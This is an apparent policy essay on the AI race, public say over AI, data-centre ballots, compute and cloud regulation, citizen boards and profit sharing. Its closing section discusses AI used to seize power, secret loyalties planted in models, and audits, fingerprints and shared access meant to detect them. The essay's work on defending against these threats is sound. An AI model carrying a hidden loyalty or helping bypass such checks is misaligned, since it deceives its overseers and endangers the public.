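*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that can stop at any moment but can't start again. If each immediately sees what the other does, they always stop. They do so no later than the point where the percentage gain in a company's profits from continuing would no longer exceed the added risk of disaster, even if its rival stood still. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may keep racing until disaster eventually strikes. Under some conditions on the payoffs, they do stop if the news travels fast enough.

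Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can also do harm, because each company would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. If each company thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, both keep racing until disaster, even if neither would actually refuse to stop.

It isn't clear whether the real companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. These statements fit an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make them, because it too gains when its rivals slow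 down.

Companies' behavior without an agreement is better evidence. In November Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Anthropic is acting as though its rivals' choices matter a great deal, since it would accept a legally required wait several times longer than the one it set itself.

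The only industry-wide commitment so far is weak. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that six companies signed a one-page White House accord in September. The accord calls for outside evaluators, and President Trump described it as "morally binding". A moral promise changes incentives only for companies that mind breaking it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to go further and give evaluators the same continuing access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. That would at least shorten the time it takes to detect a breach.

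China is harder to inspect. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, presumably because they learn from American models. If so, there is less to gain from racing alone. In the example, if the lone racer got 5.5 of the market instead of 8, restraint would be stable even at a 10% risk, because it would be worth 5 and racing 4.95.

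### Amodei and Lovely on who decides

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic is that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. The article cited several of Amodei's past remarks, including one from February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make those decisions less well.

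Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

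The distinction between governing and doing a task works well for cars but less well for a system that decides which patient gets a kidney, because that choice applies a rule about whose life comes first. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on their judgments about what to reward in people. That would be governing, although he offered it only as one possibility and said the systems could derive their standards from human values. A society could also lose control without voting to give it up, by handing over one sensible task at a time, as in gradual disempowerment.

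In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely makes the more basic argument that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether anyone should build it. Anthropic once helped gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on a constitution for Claude, but the company decided what to do with them. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments could have a say in that constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. Lovely doubts that any public would vote to build a machine meant to replace its own labour.

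Societies sometimes decide in advance whether to allow a technology, though nobody held a referendum on electricity. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove to a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and dozens of countries ban human cloning. A stronger objection to a public vote is that one country's decision wouldn't bind the others, so the problem of the race would remain.

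Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of builders and societies, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right that authoritarian states would take advantage of one. But his position leaves society to choose only how to build AI, which is what Lovely complains about.

### How organised workers changed the factory

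Economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think societies have a say in their technology. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology has often enriched a small elite, and that ordinary people shared the gains when they were organised enough to demand a share.

Acemoglu and Johnson's most important case is industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen calculates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the change partly to technologies that created new work, such as railways, and partly to politics. Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills and sent inspectors to check, unions won legal protection, and more men got the vote.

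Allen explains the same figures largely without politics. In his account, early factories needed more capital than Britain had, so profits rose first, owners reinvested them, and wages caught up once there was enough machinery for everyone. The timing partly supports him, because wages were growing before most working men could vote and while unions were still small. The reforms also changed hours and pay more than the machines, so they are good evidence that organised people can share in a technology's gains but weaker evidence that they can choose which technology they get.

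Solar power is a better example of changing direction, and Acemoglu and Johnson also use it. Governments under pressure from environmental movements subsidised solar panels when they were still expensive. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply, and the price fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. It helped that the goal was clear. It is less clear which AI research would produce tools that help workers instead of replacing them, so a government that tried to steer it could easily subsidise the wrong kind.

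The Catholic Church helped check the power of industry. Pope Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers' right to organise and encouraged Catholic trade unions. The present pope, Leo XIV, chose his name partly because of that encyclical. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). An encyclical can't force a company to act, and *Rerum Novarum* had its effect mainly through unions and political parties that could strike or win seats. People worried about AI have few organisations of that kind.

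Employees of the AI companies may have the most leverage over the technology, since their employers need them. A strike by the 1,200 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would probably get more attention than their statement did. But this leverage may not last, because Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times.

### Whether blocking a data centre steers AI

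On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 measures against data centres that passed and 13 measures in favour of them that failed. Of the measures that passed, five were full bans, twelve were partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine of the 40 results were not binding. In the remaining ballot, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for certain developments.

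The residents exercised collective agency in a plain sense, because they made a decision together and in most places it now has legal force. It is less clear that they steered AI. Steering a technology means changing what people build, what they use it for or who controls it, and a ban in one town mainly changes where data centres are built. A company that can't build in Piqua, Ohio, can try the next county. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres in operation, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Voters worried mainly about water, electricity, noise and land, so not every vote was a judgement on AI.

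Some of the measures let residents bargain as well as refuse. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A company that needs residents' consent has to offer them something, perhaps its own power supply or lower bills. If many towns did the same, sites could also become scarce enough to slow the whole American industry. This would be a crude way to steer technology, because it would delay a hospital's computers along with a weapons laboratory's and might send the largest projects to countries where the public has no vote.

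The votes may matter more as a signal to national politicians. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after making the issue central to his campaign. Unlike town councils, Congress can set conditions on how companies train and use AI.

Even a national decision has limits. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open the nuclear power station they had built at Zwentendorf. It never ran, and Austria still has no nuclear power, but it has imported electricity from neighbours that still run reactors, such as the Czech Republic and Switzerland. Similarly, residents of Piqua can keep the data centre out of town, but they can still ask a chatbot for advice, and their vote has no effect on the answers they get.

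## Proposals for sharing or checking computing power

A national government has many more options than a town like Piqua. It could change who owns AI computers, how the owners treat their customers, who receives the profits, or who sets the rules for the models. Most of these measures work only if officials can find and control the machines.

### Why governments can regulate compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs a great deal of power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can physically stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Its supply chain is dominated by a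 few firms, so a government can restrict chips without inspecting every buyer. An algorithm is much harder to control once published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Some laws already rely on these properties. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If an H100 chip averages 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip would need about 8,000 years to perform that many, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same threshold, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

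A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. A regulator needs reports from the owner to find that out, and those reports may reveal customers' private work. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute.

Small models are a further problem. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that people can train them on widely available hardware and can adapt open-weight models on decentralised networks of computers. It concludes that this makes regulating compute more important, and that governments should begin by finding out who uses these networks. That may be right, but regulators would then have to monitor many small machines, and regulating compute was attractive mainly because it avoided this.

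Sastry and colleagues also warn that regulating compute can itself centralise power. If developers need a licence to use large amounts of it, small companies may struggle to get one, and large companies may steer the regulator. Export controls strengthen the countries and firms that still have chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the rules regularly. These measures would protect ordinary users but do little to stop a president from using licences to pressure the largest developers.

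### Changing who owns the computers

Competition authorities could sue cloud companies that abuse their position, but in the United States such cases are slow and hard to win. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell rivals wholesale internet lines at a price that let them compete. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) therefore prefer rules that apply before anyone has done harm.

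One proposal would forbid companies that rent out computing power from also selling AI models. The Hepburn Act of 1906 set a precedent by barring railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. A railway that also sold coal could charge rival mines more or leave their coal at the station. A cloud company has a similar conflict of interest when it rents chips to a start-up whose product competes with its own. Separation is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check which businesses a company is in.

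Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind. Whether Amazon and Google could keep their stakes in Anthropic would depend on the rule's wording. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company didn't give a railway an interest in the coal, which left a large gap in the Hepburn Act.

One objection to separation is that companies work more efficiently when they design chips, data centres and models together. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that a regulator could leave chips and clouds together and separate both from models. Financing is a harder problem, because cloud companies would have less reason to fund the next newcomer if they couldn't own part of it. Anthropic reached the frontier with investment from Amazon and with Google's backing for its data-centre rent. Chip suppliers could still provide funding, as Broadcom did, but separation might protect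 the existing leaders from competition.

A government can also build computers of its own. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, European countries and private members, runs supercomputers for researchers and companies. Its flagship, JUPITER, opened in Germany in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Next to private fleets, these are small:

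| Computers | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 |
| One planned gigafactory, if each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 | 250,000 |
| Anthropic's compute in use, December 2025 | 1,190,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 |
| All chips that Google owned, late 2025 | 5,000,000 |

The American programmes are less developed. The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on government machines and commercial clouds. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that such a scheme could send public money to the companies it should compete with. California's CalCompute cluster is mostly a plan. SB 53 created a group to design it and left the funding to later budgets.

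None of these programmes could train a model to rival the best private ones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) proposes the more modest goal of giving universities enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. This is much cheaper, but researchers would also need access to the companies' models, which public computers don't provide.

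Lovén raises a different objection, that public computing moves the risk of capture instead of removing it. Whoever allocates time on the machines becomes the new gatekeeper. A ministry, for example, could turn down researchers who criticise its software. Open-weight models alone don't solve this, because people still need chips to examine them. Lovén proposes combining the two, for example by requiring public computing centres to provide open-weight models. Fair allocation is also possible. Panels of astronomers share out time on the Hubble Space Telescope, and since 2018 they have judged proposals without knowing who wrote them.

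### Changing how the owners behave

*Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 29%, 20% and 13% of cloud revenue. It compares this to concentration in banking, telecommunications and air travel, which governments regulate heavily. *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Tech Policy Press) argues that cloud computing, like other utilities, is too central to society to leave to the free market.

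Utility law offers several tools. Equal-access rules would require a cloud company to accept all customers, with limited exceptions, and to charge them published, uniform prices. Regulators could also cap those prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch companies, much as keeping a phone number makes it easier to change networks. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface that would let a customer move an application from one company's model to another's. The hospital that depended on one supplier would then be much less vulnerable, since the supplier couldn't turn it away at will and moving would take less work. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* outlines US legislation that combines separation with neutrality requirements.

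On 8 December 2026, the EU brought Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud "gatekeepers", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission called the two services "important gateways" for businesses in fields such as healthcare and finance. Amazon and Microsoft must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services on their clouds. Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026) explains that they have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A separate inquiry into whether the law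 suits cloud computing is still open.

A duty to serve everyone could also protect customers who do harm. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance, and a strict equal-access rule might have prevented that. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves mention making cloud companies liable for what customers do, which would push the companies to turn away more customers. Supporters of utility rules can answer that a legislature should write the exceptions. A law against hosting mass surveillance would bind all cloud companies, whether or not the press had exposed them.

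Equal access also doesn't increase the supply of chips. If customers want 300,000 chips and a cloud company has 100,000, the company could give each customer a third of what they asked for, but that might leave nobody with enough to train a large model. It could auction the chips instead, but then the richest developers would get them.

Price caps carry the greatest risk, because they could discourage companies from building data centres during a shortage. The Supreme Court similarly warned in 2004 that forcing companies to share infrastructure may weaken their incentive to invest in it. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that rules on telephone and internet lines helped online businesses to grow, and that investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform might crush. This is a good argument for requiring fair treatment and easy switching, but a weaker one for price caps.

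### Sharing the returns

Governments could leave companies in charge and take a larger share of what they earn. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large companies each year give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a fund for all American adults. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion, or a little under $100 per adult. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years.

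A tax on AI income would be simpler, but a tax on profits would raise nothing from a developer that is still losing money, and a tax on revenue would increase that developer's losses. In 2025, Amodei suggested a levy of perhaps 3% of revenue.

These measures share out money but not necessarily power. In November 2025, Norway's public fund voted its shares against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

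A law could give public funds more votes in AI companies, but whoever controlled a fund would control its votes. If the government did, a president could gain influence over every large AI company at once. Paying citizens directly avoids this, though later governments could cut the payments, as Alaska's government did.

### Citizen boards

In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes that randomly selected citizens govern the algorithms of the largest social networks and search engines. The argument starts from the standard that no group of political, social or economic elites should control how the public sphere functions, meaning all the ways people form public opinion, from debate to protest. Aytac thinks this standard fits several theories of democracy. Some theorists value open discussion, republicans want citizens to be able to resist the powerful, and realists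 want to keep elites from capturing the state.

Aytac argues that large platforms fail the standard in three ways. First, a feed has to make some posts more visible than others, so someone has to decide what counts as treating people equally. If a feed promotes reasoned argument and one party's supporters offer more of it, applying the same rule to everyone gives that party more attention. Showing people what they already like isn't neutral either, because a minority then has a harder time winning over the majority. Aytac argues that a few companies shouldn't make this choice, but doesn't say which choice is right.

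Platforms also influence the press. Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of news sites' outside traffic in 2017, which gave editors a strong reason to publish what the algorithms promoted. When Facebook prioritised posts from friends and family in 2016, news outlets became much less visible. The third failing is that citizens don't control the algorithms, which they could use to draw attention to subjects that powerful people prefer to keep off the agenda.

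Aytac doesn't think markets can fix concentrated power over public debate. Breaking up a social network would split the audience that makes it valuable for that debate. Letting users buy their own ranking algorithms would spread power more widely, but people might then have too little in common to argue about. State regulation would give politicians control of the debate about their own conduct, which Aytac compares to letting a defendant choose the jury.

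Under one proposal, each large platform would have a board of 51 citizens in each country, working inside the company. A lottery would select the members, with adjustments to make the board resemble the population. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced every year, and would be paid enough for people without savings to take part. Ten experts, one from each of the country's ten largest parties, would train and advise them.

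The board could inspect the company's algorithms, block a new one, suspend an old one, or require a change. It could also commission a university or another outside team to build an algorithm, and the company would have to cooperate. The board would explain its decisions at public hearings. Courts could check whether a decision really concerned public debate and respected free speech and equality law, but not whether it was wise.

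Board members would learn partly through "adversarial proceedings", in which rival experts would question one another in front of them, much as lawyers cross-examine witnesses. The board would have to hold such a session whenever it set its agenda. Campaign groups could send speakers if they collected enough signatures, so a group that thought Google was hiding abortion services could make its case to the board directly.

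Aytac answers several objections:

- **Citizens can't understand the technology.** They don't need to write code to see whether an algorithm makes more mistakes about one group than another. If nobody can explain an algorithm, company directors can't either, and the board could insist on a simpler one.
- **Users already get what they like.** A smoker may want a cigarette and still vote for a smoking ban. Board members might likewise choose a less addictive feed than they would click on.
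- **Companies exist to earn money for shareholders.** Legal scholars disagree about this, and lawmakers could make an exception for companies that shape public debate.
- **Nobody elected the board.** Nobody elected the company either, and the board would take over the company's power, not parliament's.

The last reply is right but incomplete, because 51 people are a small sample. If 45% of citizens support a change, there is about a 24% chance that most members of a board chosen by simple lottery will support it. Aytac admits that 51 is far from ideal but thinks a larger group would find it hard to work together. The discussions could also change members' minds, which is part of their purpose. A bigger weakness is the role of parties, since politicians would choose the people who train the board and run the lottery. In the United States, eight of the ten experts would come from parties that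 get very few votes.

The proposal covers feeds and search engines, not chips. It could extend fairly naturally to how chatbots discuss politics, since a slant there would also affect public debate. It fits a cloud company's contract with a hospital much less well, and Himmelreich's doubts about adding participation are stronger there.

### Sharing power and bargaining over information

The political theorist Danielle Allen wants citizens to have real power throughout society, including in the economy. In Allen's "power-sharing liberalism", the right to take part in politics is as important as private freedoms such as property and worship, and a government may not trade it away for prosperity. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), by Allen and colleagues, applies this to technology. It argues that governments should invest in public goods, skilled officials and democratic institutions as well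 as prevent harm. On this view, a generous income from AI wouldn't make up for losing a say in how the country uses it. The framework is too general to settle whether a state should buy chips or regulate cloud computing, but it rules out relying on payments alone.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that people can gain leverage over AI companies by bargaining collectively over the information those companies still need from them. Models learn from the work of journalists, scientists and artists, but copying that work costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the value then goes to whoever can gather and process information on a large scale. Vincent and colleagues want producers to form groups that negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting,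 and to make it harder for companies to take material without asking.

Sellers who agree on a price may be breaking competition law, so the groups would need a legal exemption. Authors got something similar without an exemption in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated books. But they sued over books the company had already taken, and a lawsuit gives them no say over later models.

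Vincent and colleagues think that regulation alone will fail because AI companies have so much political influence, and that open models mainly help people with the capital to use them. Their own plan could fail if companies can train on old data, on material from people who don't join, or on other models' output. It gives people leverage only while developers need new human work, so it would be most useful early. It would also favour people whose work is hard to replace. A specialist medical journal, for example, could probably bargain much harder than someone who posts restaurant reviews.

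### Checks on a seizure of power

A small group might use AI to take power even if many companies shared the world's chips. Forethought therefore recommends rules for how AI systems behave, technical ways of enforcing them, and outside bodies that can detect violations.

Proposed rules would require AI systems to follow the law, bar government systems from serving a political party, and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Models would also have to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or build a secret loyalty into a later model.

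Developers have begun to write limits on helping people seize power into their models' guidelines. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids it to help any group seize illegitimate and extreme power over society, even if Anthropic asks. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one. Anthropic could also rewrite it, and training doesn't guarantee that Claude will obey it.

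Outside auditors could check AI models for secret loyalties. Forethought wants them to see the training data, the model's internal workings and, ideally, the code and its full history of changes. Several organisations could then keep a digital fingerprint of the audited model, a short code calculated from all its parameters. If anyone later altered the model, it would no longer match the fingerprint. Security measures would also have to restrict the chief executive, for example by requiring two people to approve any use of a version without safeguards.

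Forethought argues that the most dangerous AI abilities should be neither public nor controlled by a single group. Auditors, government safety institutes, and officials in both the executive and the legislature could share access and monitor one another's use. This accepts part of the security case for central control, since terrorists would still be denied access.

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these checks first. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist, that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and that many leaders would never attempt a coup without an easy opportunity. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly supports the point about contracts, since the government couldn't make Anthropic change its terms but could punish the company and look for a more compliant supplier. Limits in law would be harder to avoid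 than limits in one company's contract.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose extending checks and balances to AI. They treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and companies, without claiming that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. This could help lawmakers notice power that no single official or manager directs. It could also let companies blame their AI systems for harm, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

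### Which proposals address which problems

No proposal deals with all five of the main worries about concentrated computing power, and some could make one worry worse while easing another.

| Proposal | Domination | Unequal influence | Lost leverage | Seizure of power | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and licensing of compute | No | Could worsen it | No | Mixed: exposes secret projects but strengthens the government | Could worsen it for importers |
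| Separating clouds from models | Partly | Slightly | No | Slightly | No |
| Public computing | Partly, as a fallback | No | No | Partly, if independent researchers can use it | Partly, but most chips are still American |
| Equal access and easy switching | Yes, against sudden withdrawal | No | No | No | Partly, if there is a domestic alternative |
| Public funds and AI taxes | No | Partly | Provides income, not bargaining power | No | No |
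| Citizen boards | Partly, on platforms | Yes, in public debate | No | Slightly | Partly, on foreign platforms |
| Bargaining over information | Partly | Partly | Yes, while developers need new human work | No | No |
| Model rules, audits and shared access | Partly | No | No | Yes, unless a leader removes them | No |
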